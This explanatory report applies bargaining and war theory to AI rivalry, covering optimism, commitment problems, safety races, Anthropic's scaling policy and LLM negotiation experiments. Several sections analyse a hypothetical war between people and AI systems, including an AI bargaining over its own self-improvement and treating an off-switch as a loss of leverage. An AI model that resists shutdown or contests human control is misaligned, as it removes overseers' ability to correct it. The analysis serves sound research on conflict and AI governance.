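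When the two sides settle, their estimates are still 11 percentage points apart. The gap would take about 95 rounds to become too small to cause delay, but they settle much earlier because each has become harder to persuade, so there is less to gain by waiting. If both held their original views ten times as firmly, they would settle at once, with the gap still at 25 points. In this model, optimists therefore delay more when they are more open to changing their minds.

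Vasserman and Yildiz (2019), in *Pretrial negotiations under optimism*, apply the idea to lawsuits. A plaintiff and a defendant negotiate before a fixed trial date, and both pay legal fees every day. On any day, evidence may appear that shows how the judge will rule, such as a surveillance tape or an internal memo. Once it appears, they settle immediately, for an amount S if the evidence favours the plaintiff and for nothing if it favours the defendant.

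The plaintiff thinks a ruling in its favour is more likely than the defendant does. If their estimates of that probability differ by y, their expectations about the settlement after the evidence appears differ by yS. They wait as long as the chance of evidence appearing on a given day, multiplied by yS, is greater than their combined costs for that day. Suppose S is $1 million, y is 0.2 and the chance is 1% a day. Waiting then looks worth $2,000 a day to the two sides together, so they wait if their combined costs are $1,500 a day but settle at once if the costs are $2,500.

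If no evidence appears, the outcome depends on who has more bargaining power. A plaintiff with more power can claim part of the legal fees that a settlement saves the defendant, so S falls as the trial approaches, and the parties have less reason to wait. Vasserman and Yildiz find that in this case the parties settle some days before the deadline if y is low, at the deadline if it is moderate, and not at all if it is high. If the defendant has more power, S rises as the trial approaches, and the parties settle either at the beginning or at the deadline.

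The model predicts many settlements at the beginning, then fewer, then a jump at the end. This fits some of the data. In a study of civil cases in Arizona that Vasserman and Yildiz cite, 70% settled within 30 days of the trial date and 13% on the date itself. But models based on private information can produce the same pattern, so the timing of settlements is weak evidence that optimism caused the delay.

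When the plaintiff has more bargaining power, Vasserman and Yildiz recommend early discovery (discovery is the stage at which the parties collect evidence). An upcoming evaluation of two rival AI systems could delay a settlement, as upcoming discovery can, if both developers expect to do well in it. Announcing the evaluation six months ahead would give both a reason to hold out until then, while running it immediately would not.

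### How optimistic negotiators are

Vasserman and Yildiz also summarise evidence that negotiators overrate their chances. In one survey, American lawyers named a minimum goal for a case and estimated their chance of meeting it. Lawyers with at least ten years of experience estimated 63% on average, but only 55% met their goals. For less experienced lawyers, the figures were 64% and 54%. Individual estimates ranged from about 20% to about 90%, but at most levels of confidence the lawyers succeeded about half the time.

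If both sides' lawyers overestimated their chances by 9 points, their estimates would be 18 points (0.18) apart, slightly too little to prevent a deal when the costs total 0.2. But the survey is only a rough guide to mutual optimism, because both sides of a case can meet their minimum goals.

An experiment by Neale and Bazerman (1983) avoids this problem. It used *final-offer arbitration*, in which an arbitrator has to choose one side's last offer. Only one offer can win, so the estimates should average 50%, but participants gave their own offers a 68% chance of winning on average. Two such negotiators would differ by 0.36 in their estimates of one side's chance of winning, more than enough to prevent a deal in the race for compute. Vasserman and Yildiz argue that selection could not explain this average if the participants had a common prior.

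Optimism doesn't explain every delay. Yildiz mentions a study of labour negotiations by Farber and Bazerman (1989), in which excessive optimism couldn't account for the patterns observed. The evidence also comes from people. An AI agent trained on human negotiations might have the same bias, but a survey of lawyers can't establish that it does.

### When the same evidence fits several explanations

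More evidence won't always correct a mistaken estimate. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) considers cases in which several models of an opponent predict exactly the same behaviour, so no amount of that behaviour can show which model is right. *Weak identifiability* is the more general problem, in which the models' predictions are so similar that a realistic amount of data can't separate them.

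One example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a pot of money, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses. People often refuse low offers, perhaps because they dislike unfair treatment, or perhaps because they want a reputation for refusing so that they get better offers later.

Suppose a responder regards any share below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting such a share feels like a loss of F, and refusing it brings an expected future benefit of I, so the responder accepts only if the share is larger than F + I. One model sets F at 0.15 and I at 0.05, and another swaps the two values. Both predict that the responder refuses shares up to 0.2 and accepts larger ones, so after a million games an observer would still give the two models the same probabilities as at the start.

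The difference matters once the players know they will never meet again, which makes reputation worthless. The responder then refuses shares up to 0.15 under the first model but only up to 0.05 under the second. A proposer who is 90% sure of the second model does best by offering just over 0.05. If the first model is correct, the responder refuses that offer and both get nothing.

Clifton expects this problem to be severe among strategic agents, because there are more possible models when each agent also has to model what the other thinks of it, and because agents may act to hide their motives. He suggests choosing an agent's initial beliefs carefully and making sure it can consider many models at once.

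In the race for compute, B might refuse a low offer because it is strong, or because it wants a reputation for toughness before it negotiates with other rivals. A would lower its estimate of its own chance of winning in the first case but not in the second. Watching B refuse more low offers might not help A tell which is true. A could learn more from other evidence, such as how B responds in a talk that B knows no other rival will hear about.

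### How one result can push two sides apart

The same evidence can make disagreement worse if the two sides use different models to interpret it. Suppose both developers think B's AI system is 50% likely to be strong, so both put A's chance of winning at 55%. B's system then gets a very high score on a public test.

B thinks 80% of strong models and 20% of weak ones get a high score on the test, so for B the score quadruples the odds that its model is strong. A suspects that developers of weak models train them on the test questions, so it thinks 30% of strong models and 60% of weak ones get a high score. For A, the same result halves the odds. The table shows what happens if B's model gets more high scores on similar tests.

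| High scores | A: chance that B is strong | B: chance that B is strong | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 33% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 20% | 94% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 11% | 98% | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The first high score moves the two developers' estimates apart, but a deal is still possible until the second. Both developers apply Bayes' rule correctly throughout, and each becomes more confident with every new score.

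METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that such different readings are possible, because the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. To settle their disagreement, A and B would need a test for which their theories predict different results. For example, A would expect B's model to do badly on new, secret questions, while B would expect it to do well.

### Agreeing on a model first

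*Collaborative game specification* (Clifton, 2021) proposes that agents agree on a common model of their situation before they bargain. Each agent reports its own model, the agents combine the reports by an agreed method such as averaging, and they use the combined model to choose a settlement.

In one version of the game of Chicken, each side can insist or give way, and both suffer if both insist. Each agent has a slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs and normally plays its part in the outcome that looks best for the two of them in total. Their errors are independent, so a quarter of the time each concludes that the other should give way, and they end up in conflict. If they averaged their estimates first, they would both choose the same outcome.

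An agent could gain by misreporting its model. If A reports 0.7 and B reports 0.4, the average is 0.55, but A can raise this to 0.6 by reporting 0.8. Clifton proposes that agents refuse to combine models that are too far apart. Suppose B refuses whenever the reports differ by more than 0.35. A's exaggeration would then end the process, but so would honest reports of 0.75 and 0.35. Some risk of failure is unavoidable, because if agents never refused, they could gain by lying.

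A more basic difficulty arises if A and B really believe their estimates. Averaging would give A a share of 0.55, but A values racing at 0.6. B would get 0.45, but values racing at 0.5. Averaging works in Clifton's example because both estimates are noisy versions of the same truth, so an agent that understands this should trust the average more than its own figure. A has no reason to trust the average more if it thinks B is simply wrong. It would have to commit to averaging before it knew the result, perhaps because its developer expected the method to give better results over many negotiations.

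Clifton lists other problems. The agents may agree on a model that predicts conflict, or on one that is wrong. For instance, two sides that both underestimate the risk of false alarms might agree to put nuclear weapons on a hair trigger. Training agents to build explicit models and maximise an expected payoff could also make them behave dangerously outside negotiations. And developers would first have to coordinate on training their agents this way, which is itself a bargaining problem.

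### Would people and AI systems disagree about their chances?

Goldstein argues that people and advanced AI systems would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war between them. In his version of the model, the winner gets the whole prize except for a fraction d that the war destroys. If A wins with probability p, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B.

He gives the bargaining range as p(1 − d) to (1 − p)(1 − d), but the second amount is B's minimum share. A can get at most what remains after B receives that minimum, so A's share ranges from p(1 − d) to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). With p = 0.5 and d = 0.2, the printed formula gives the single point 0.4, while the correct range is 0.4 to 0.6.

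His condition for disagreement has a similar mistake. It should compare A's minimum with 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), using B's estimate of p. With that correction, no deal is possible when the two sides' estimates of p differ by more than d/(1 − d), which is 0.25 if d = 0.2. The corrections don't weaken his argument, which only requires that a large enough disagreement prevents a deal.

Goldstein gives seven reasons why an AI system's strength is hard to estimate. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory. The fighting might be mostly digital, which has little precedent, and weapons that work on people, such as biological ones, may not affect machines. There are no earlier wars between people and AI systems to learn from. The systems' reasoning is hard to interpret, they can behave unpredictably in new environments, and they make decisions much faster than people do.

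He recognises that this doesn't yet show the two sides would disagree, because the same difficulty could leave both equally unsure. If neither side knows anything and both put p at 0.5, they can settle easily. Whether poor evidence causes disagreement depends on where the two sides start, as the race for compute shows.

In the first two rows of the table, both developers start out thinking B is 50% likely to be strong. Each then privately tests B's model, and A's result suggests that B is weak while B's suggests that it is strong. In the last two rows, A starts at 10% and B at 90%, and both see the same "strong" result.

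| Starting beliefs | Accuracy of the test | A's estimate of its chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 55% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| The same | 90% | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Different | 55% | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Different | 90% | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

A deal is possible only when the gap between the developers' beliefs is at most 0.2. A poor test teaches the developers little, so their beliefs stay about as far apart as they were. This keeps them close together if they start from the same beliefs, but if they start from different beliefs, a good test is what brings them close enough to settle. Goldstein's seven reasons therefore explain why an existing disagreement might last without explaining why it would arise.

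He gives three further reasons why the two sides might still disagree after seeing the evidence. One is that people and AI systems may use very different methods to analyse evidence, so their predictions may diverge. This is plausible, but the predictions could diverge in either direction. If the system rates its own chances lower than people do, the disagreement makes a deal easier. Different methods prevent a deal only when each side's method happens to favour that side.

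His second reason does suggest a direction for the disagreement, since it could lead humans to underestimate AI systems. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever be real agents, and decision-makers who think this way may treat their own victory as certain. With costs of 0.1 on each side, they would concede at most 0.1 of whatever was in dispute, so a system that put its own chance of winning above 0.2 would rather fight. This is the strongest of the three reasons, although it depends on those doubts lasting until a system is about as powerful as humanity. By then people would probably have seen much evidence against them.

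Goldstein expects bluffing to have a larger effect than usual because what AI systems can do is so uncertain. But a side that expects bluffs will discount them. Bluffing mainly stops the two sides from sharing what they know, which can cause a war even if they started from the same beliefs.

Goldstein assumes that both sides largely act rationally, and he presents war as possible even if both play their best strategies. His first two reasons are hard to reconcile with this. Aumann's result implies that two rational sides that know each other's estimates can keep disagreeing only if they started from different probabilities, and treating victory as certain looks more like a mistake than a different starting probability.

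One of his remedies is to design AI systems that analyse information as people do. This would reduce disagreements caused by different methods, but a system that closely copied human reasoning might also copy human overconfidence. Two negotiators who each gave their own offer a 68% chance would be 36 points apart even though they used much the same method.

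## When both sides agree on strength and still do not settle

Two developers that know everything about each other's models may still race if they expect their relative strength to change. Suppose the owner of the compute has two blocks to give away, one today and one tomorrow, each worth 1. Developer A would win a race today with probability 0.7, but both developers know that developer B is training a much better model, which will cut A's chance to 0.2 by tomorrow.

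### A promise that B would break

If they race today, the winner takes both blocks and each side loses 0.1. A expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3, and B expects 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. If they settle today, they divide today's block and bargain again tomorrow.

- Today, B can give A at most the whole block, which is worth 1.
- Tomorrow, racing will be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to A. If B makes tomorrow's offer, A gets 0.1.

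Settling is therefore worth at most 1.1 to A, so A races. B would much rather have settled on those terms, which would have given it 0.9 instead of 0.5.

Other deals would suit both. If A took all of today's block and 0.4 of tomorrow's, A would have 1.4 and B would have 0.6, each 0.1 more than from racing. But tomorrow B could refuse to hand over the 0.4, knowing that A would accept 0.1 rather than race. This is a *commitment problem*, in which both sides prefer a deal to the contest but one of them would later have a reason to break it. Testing the models wouldn't help, because neither developer is wrong about anything.

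As with hidden strength, two companies could avoid the race by signing an enforceable contract, here one that covers both blocks. Rival states could not do this, and neither could an AI system and the people it was bargaining with.

B can prevent a race if it can give up enough today to make up for the fall in A's chance of winning. For example, if A's chance were going to be 0.5 tomorrow, B could prevent the race by giving A 0.9 of today's block. If B will make tomorrow's offer, A races only if its chance will fall by more than B's chance of winning today, which is 0.3 here. A developer whose chance today is 0.5 or less would therefore never race for this reason.

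A smaller fall is enough to make A race if more of the prize lies in the future. With ten blocks still to come after today, all divided at tomorrow's odds, the fall needs to be just over 0.03.

B can also do better by slowing down. If it held its new model back so that A's chance fell only to 0.4, A would settle for a total of 1.3 and B would get 0.7, compared with 0.5 from racing. B could break a promise to slow down, but A can check whether B is keeping it while A is still strong enough to respond.

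### How a forecast can start the race

Now suppose neither developer knows whether B's training run will work. The run works with probability s, in which case A's chance falls to 0.2. Otherwise A's chance stays at 0.7. B makes the offers on both days.

Settling is worth up to 1 + 0.1s + 0.6(1 − s) = 1.6 − 0.5s to A. Racing today is worth 1.3, so A races only if s is above 0.6. At s = 0.5, B offers A 0.95 of today's block and they settle.

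Suppose an outside evaluator could tell both developers in advance whether the run will work. Half the time the answer would be yes, and A would then race. The forecast would therefore raise the chance of a race from zero to 50%. A's expected payoff would stay at 1.3, while B's would fall from 0.7 to 0.6.

Making the forecast more accurate doesn't make races less frequent. A forecast that is right 80% of the time predicts success half the time, as a perfect one does, and A races whenever the forecast predicts success. In the earlier tests of B's present strength, by contrast, races happened when the test was wrong, so a perfect test prevented them.

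The forecast can also help. If A already thinks the run is 70% likely to work, it will race unless it learns the run will fail, so a perfect forecast lowers the chance of a race from 100% to 70%. Information about a coming shift is harmful when the parties would have settled without that information.

B therefore wants A to know about the strength it has now, because that can improve B's terms, but it may want to hide strength it will have later.

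### Whether AI will shift power this quickly

Goldstein expects shifts in power to be a major cause of war between people and AI systems, with people in A's position. An attack meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger is a *preventive war*. His example is Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The rising side may also expect an attack and strike first.

He expects large shifts for three reasons. The first is *scaling laws*, the finding that each tenfold increase in data or computing power improves a language model's accuracy by a predictable amount. The second is *emergent capabilities*, which appear suddenly as models grow. The third is that AI systems may speed up the development of better ones.

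The first two reasons support each other less than they seem to. Shifts that follow a scaling law are predictable but may be gradual, and Goldstein cites a 1996 argument by Fearon that rational parties may be able to bargain their way through gradual shifts. Emergent capabilities are sudden, but if nobody can predict them, A can only assign a probability to one appearing. In the example, A settles unless that probability is above 60%.

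Self-improvement could produce a fast and foreseeable shift. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, and gives the example of a developer whose yearly progress normally equals a ninefold increase in compute. At double the rate, a year's progress would equal an 81-fold increase. If B progressed at the doubled rate for a year and A at the normal rate, B would gain ninefold relative to A. If capability rose in proportion to compute, this would cut A's chance from 0.7 to about 0.2 in the contest formula with m = 1. That assumption makes the shift look larger than it would usually be, because capability usually rises much more slowly than compute.

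In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier, lower threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it. This is some evidence that Goldstein's third reason is no longer hypothetical, though it doesn't show that one developer would benefit while its rivals made no progress.

Some disputes are about the shift in power itself. If people and an AI system bargain over whether the system may improve itself, even a limited right to do so increases its power somewhat. A system that accepts an off-switch, by contrast, becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein thinks compromise on such questions is unusually difficult.

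States could face an extreme version of this problem. If the first country to build superhuman AI became too powerful for anyone to punish, other countries would have little reason to trust its earlier promises, even a sincere promise to share the benefits. A rival that expected this might attack while it still could.

### Why the declining side might still wait

A lead in AI may not affect the outcome very much. A races if its chance falls below 0.4. For that chance to fall this far from 0.7, B's capability relative to A's must grow by a factor of more than 3.5 if m = 1, but only about 1.3 if m = 5.

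But doubt about the value of m doesn't necessarily prevent a race. Suppose both sides know that B will double its capability relative to A. A's chance tomorrow would be 0.54 if m = 1 and 0.07 if m = 5. A would race if it thought m = 5 was at least about 30% likely.

The cost of fighting also matters, though less simply than in the one-period case. If a race costs A 0.1 on either day, that cost lowers what A expects from racing today and what it can demand tomorrow by the same amount, so it doesn't affect A's choice between them. But if the cost is above 0.2, A would rather get nothing tomorrow than race, and above 0.4 it would rather settle today as well. A war between nuclear powers could easily cost more than 0.4. The argument for a preventive attack is therefore stronger for sabotage or a trade restriction than for open war.

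A declining side may also trust that its rival will be content with what it has. Goldstein notes that a rising power with a productive trading relationship may have less reason to demand new terms.

Experiments offer some support for the basic mechanism. In *Rationalist Experiments on War*, Kai Quek found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict between players in a laboratory. When they expected power to shift, private information made little further difference. The experiment is useful because it separates two causes that usually occur together in real wars. But players who learn the odds from an experimenter don't have to notice a shift in time or agree on its size. Private information may also have added little because the shift had already caused so much conflict, so the result doesn't show that hidden strength is harmless when power is stable.

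### Knowing who leads, and cutting corners

The race considered so far wastes only 0.1 per side. A race to build powerful AI could be much worse if developers neglect safety to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how this danger depends on what the developers know about each other.

In their model, each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system works. The number e is *enmity*, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

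If everyone knows everyone's capability, what matters is the leader's lead, Δ.

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth less than s − Δ to it.
2. If the second team lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s.
3. The second team gives up the chase if (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which is the same as saying that s is at most Δ/e.

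The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is the size of its lead, or full safety if Δ is larger than e. At e = 1, a lead of 0.5 means a 50% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance.

If each of two teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), capped at 1, so weak teams take the most risk. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose μ/(2e), also capped at 1. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams.

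| Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (μ) | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each knows its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is always safest in this model. Whether private information is safer than public information depends on the model's other parameters. With private information, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, because the stronger team wins. With public information, a reckless winner is likely whenever the two teams are close in capability. Both situations become rarer as μ rises, but the chance that both teams are weak falls faster, so public information is riskier at high μ.

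Adding competitors usually increases the risk. At e = 1 and μ = 2, the risk under public information rises from 42% with two teams to 67% with five.

The least realistic case today is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2013 that this case was close to reality, because AI teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Developers now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is between private and public information about capability.

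### When public information makes a race safer

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If one side's score is ahead by k, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−mk))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The parameter m does the same job as in the earlier contest formula, but it applies to the difference between the scores instead of their ratio. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1 and an 88% chance at m = 20.

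Publishing capabilities reduces competition between rivals that turn out to be far apart, but leads close rivals to cut corners to get ahead. When small leads decide the race, the added corner-cutting can outweigh the reduced competition. When luck matters more, cutting corners gains little even in a close race, so public information is safer. In one set of simulations, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, the switch between these two cases comes when a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning (m = 6).

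The difference may be small in that example. If the better score always wins, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% with the same numbers, whether capabilities are public or private. Changing m has a larger effect, since risk generally rises as small leads become more decisive.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the two effects with historical cases. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, perhaps hoping the United States would stop competing, but the Americans built faster. By 1961 they had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviets had only 4. Verified information about a wide gap might have prevented some of that buildup. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

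These cases show that both reactions are possible but not how common each is, because they were chosen to fit the paper's categories. A missile build-up also differs from neglecting safety in a laboratory.

A wide gap in strength can also be dangerous. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related model in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A laggard that is far behind may be desperate enough to take chances that a close competitor would not.

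The danger also grows if the loser can cause a disaster, as a developer might by releasing an unsafe model before the race is over. Each side's caution then protects everyone but slows only that side. If the winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9, and neither side knows its own or the other's capability, each chooses a level of safety 45% lower than when only the winner's safety matters, as long as both were taking some risk to begin with.

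### Promises that depend on who is ahead

These models suggest that a developer with a large lead can be more careful than one in a close race and still win. Suppose developer A has a capability of 1 and developer B has 0.9, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the higher score (capability minus safety level) always wins. A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If A raises its safety level to 0.7, B wins instead and the chance of disaster is still 50%. But if B's capability is only 0.7, A can raise its safety level to almost 0.8 and still win, which cuts the risk to just over 20%.

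Anthropic has used a similar argument about its own conduct. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's old policy committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, no longer commits the company to meeting its recommended safety standards regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

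The policy adds commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In April the company clarified that it can still pause when the policy does not require it. The July version keeps both the argument and the commitments that depend on competitors.

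The old pledge was also less binding than it looked. *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its key commitments if other developers were not making similar ones.

Anthropic's argument is strongest if small leads decide the race. In the close race above, A's extra caution achieved nothing because B was certain to win. At m = 1, B would win only about 52% of the time, and A's extra caution would lower the chance of disaster from 50% to about 40%, provided B did not become less cautious in response. A developer that slows down only when it has a clear lead gives up that benefit.

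A lead condition also makes information about strength more important and harder to get. Someone has to decide whether the lead is significant, but the evaluations described earlier put the gap between leading American and Chinese models at anywhere from 4 to 8 months. If A will slow down only when it is far ahead, B also has a reason to look weak, so that A slows down and B can catch up. In the dispute over compute, B wanted to look strong to get a larger share.

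Conditions based on what competitors do avoid this problem, but they require each developer to know what safeguards the others use. If every developer waits for proof that the others are being careful, they may never start. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is good enough. Such an outside body could also enforce an agreement to pace development, so neither side would have to rely on the other's promise.

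*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that can enforce itself. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The laggard keeps to the deal because breaking it would mean losing future discoveries. When the rewards of being first are high, whether the pact works depends on how far apart the parties are, so they would still need to know the size of the gap. The shared testing practices on the agenda of the planned US–China dialogue could provide some evidence of it.

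### Demands that do not fit together

Even if relative strength is known and stable, two sides can fail to agree on how to divide what they save by settling. In the earlier example of a single block of compute, A has a 0.7 chance of winning a race, and racing costs each developer 0.1 of the block's value. Both therefore do better by settling than by racing if A's share is between 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose each developer must commit to a demand before seeing the other's, and they split anything left over equally.

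| | B demands 0.35 | B demands 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **A demands 0.75** | Race: A expects 0.6, B expects 0.2 | A gets 0.75, B gets 0.25 |
| **A demands 0.65** | A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 | A gets 0.7, B gets 0.3 |

Each side expects to do better by making its higher demand if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to do the same. If both put that chance at 40%, both make the higher demand and they race, because they misjudged what the other would demand and not how strong it was.

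Advanced AI systems might avoid this by having one agent look at the other's demand before choosing its own. Center on Long-Term Risk's model allows this because each agent bargains through a program that can respond to the other agent's program. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why an agent might still choose not to look. The other agent can write its program to demand more from anyone who looks first, on the assumption that an agent that looks is probably willing to adjust.

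In the example, suppose A's program demands 0.75 if B has looked. B then gets 0.25 by looking and giving way. If B instead locks in a demand of 0.35 without looking, it gets 0.35 when A makes the lower demand and 0.2 when A makes the higher one. Locking in is better for B on average unless B thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to make the higher demand.

B could also write a program that lowers its demand only when the two demands conflict. A can penalise that in the same way, by demanding more from any program that does this.

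Some people hope advanced agents will reason so similarly that an agent that chooses a fair demand can treat its choice as strong evidence that the other will do the same. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can share an ideal theory of decision-making but still model the situation differently, notice different evidence or take different shortcuts. He thinks there may be several groups of rational agents, whose members can accurately predict others in their own group but not agents outside it. This suggests that two copies of one model are less likely to clash than two systems from rival developers.

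DiGiovanni also doubts that agents will learn enough from each other's past behaviour. Earlier negotiations may have had much lower stakes, and agents may have changed how they reason since then. He argues that bargaining could fail, but he does not claim that failure is inevitable and gives no data on how often it would happen.

Evidence about strength can help by suggesting an obvious division, or *focal point*, such as a share equal to A's chance of winning. But there may be more than one focal point. If A's cost of racing were only 0.02, the range for its share would run from 0.68 to 0.8. A would get 0.7 if its share equaled its chance of winning, and 0.74 if the two sides split the savings from not racing equally. If B committed to the first rule and A to the second, their demands would add up to 1.04.

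Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would lack focal points for limiting a war. Human enemies have sometimes treated coastlines as boundaries or agreed to spare civilians, but an AI system may have no territory and no civilians. In his example, each side would limit its attacks only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same.

The Center on Long-Term Risk leaves private information out of its model. It acknowledges that real bargaining will involve some, but says that including it probably wouldn't change which measures against AI conflict are most promising. It has in mind *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents bargain that leave each agent at least as well off as it would otherwise have been, however the negotiation goes.

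That may be right for changes that don't affect the agents' demands, but it is less convincing for measures that simply make conflict less destructive. When A is unsure of B's strength, it is more willing to risk a race if the race wastes less. If A thinks B is 70% likely to be strong, cutting the waste from 0.1 to 0.02 per side raises the chance of a race from zero to 70%.

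## What AI agents do with information about the other side

Researchers have begun experiments in which language models bargain with each other. Few of these experiments vary the two sides' relative strength. Most vary bargaining skill, by giving one side a better model, or vary what each side knows about the other's preferences.

### Skill with strength held fixed

Anthropic's Project Deal tested the effect of negotiating skill by running four copies of the company's office market at once. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 represented all 69 employees. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. An item is worth the same to its owner whichever model sells it, so the assignment changed how well the agents negotiated without changing the owners' no-deal values.

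The 186 deals all come from one of the all-Opus markets, so they can't show the difference between the models. To measure that difference, Anthropic compared the prices of 161 items that sold in at least two markets. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

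People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. Participants saw their results from all four markets before they answered, but their items differed between markets as well as their prices, so a purchase they liked may have made up for a bad price. In an ordinary market, they would have seen only one result and had nothing to compare it to.

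Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, compared agents with a theoretical benchmark. A buyer and a seller negotiated how many units the buyer would order and what it would pay. The buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, and the seller thought both equally likely. The two sides alternated offers for up to ten rounds and got nothing if they failed to agree. Their relative strength didn't vary, because neither side had a contest to fall back on.

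In Liang and Xu's main set of 2,160 negotiations, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the available profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for the rational bargainers in the benchmark. When each round of delay cost both sides 10%, the agents kept 74.7% of the available profit, while the rational bargainers kept 97.5%. Liang and Xu treat these losses as a stress test because a round between two language models takes only seconds.

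Some of the delay seems to come from the sellers' opening offers. The best order is about 80 units if demand is high and 40 if it is low. In the benchmark, the seller's offer is designed to distinguish high-demand buyers from low-demand ones, but sellers who moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, as if they were bargaining with an average buyer. The equivalent mistake in the race for compute would be for A to demand 0.65, halfway between the safe demand and the risky one. At q = 0.5, this is worth 0.475 to A, less than either the safe or the risky demand.

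Liang and Xu also paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the profit.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 buys** | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5-mini buys** | 35.2% | 41.9% |

The stronger model, GPT-5.2, did better than GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. When selling to the other, GPT-5.2 held out for an average of 2.46 rounds, while GPT-5-mini settled after 2.03. Between companies, however, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it bargained. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to the leading models from OpenAI and Google.

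Some agents accepted less than their no-deal value, which no party in the theory would do. Their instructions were to reject any deal that would lose money, but 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's ended in a contract that lost money for one side. Both are older models that don't reason step by step before answering. The most capable models never accepted a losing deal when they bargained with copies of themselves. An agent that makes this mistake could give away the compute no matter how strong its developer was.

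### When one side has the better position

Liang and Xu also varied patience, and the prompts told both agents how patient each side was. When each round of delay reduced the buyer's profit by 60% and the seller's by 10%, the agents gave the buyer 40% of the total, compared with about 13% in the benchmark. When the seller was less patient, the agents gave the buyer 71%, compared with about 91% in the benchmark. The buyer's share was higher when it was the more patient side, but the difference was only about 40% as large as the theory predicts.

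Agents might underreact to strength in the same way. Suppose two agents know A's chance of winning the race but move only 40% of the way from an equal split towards a split that matches that chance. If A's chance is 0.4, they would give A 0.46 of the compute, which both would accept. If A's chance is 0.7, they would give A 0.58, which is less than the 0.6 it could expect from racing.

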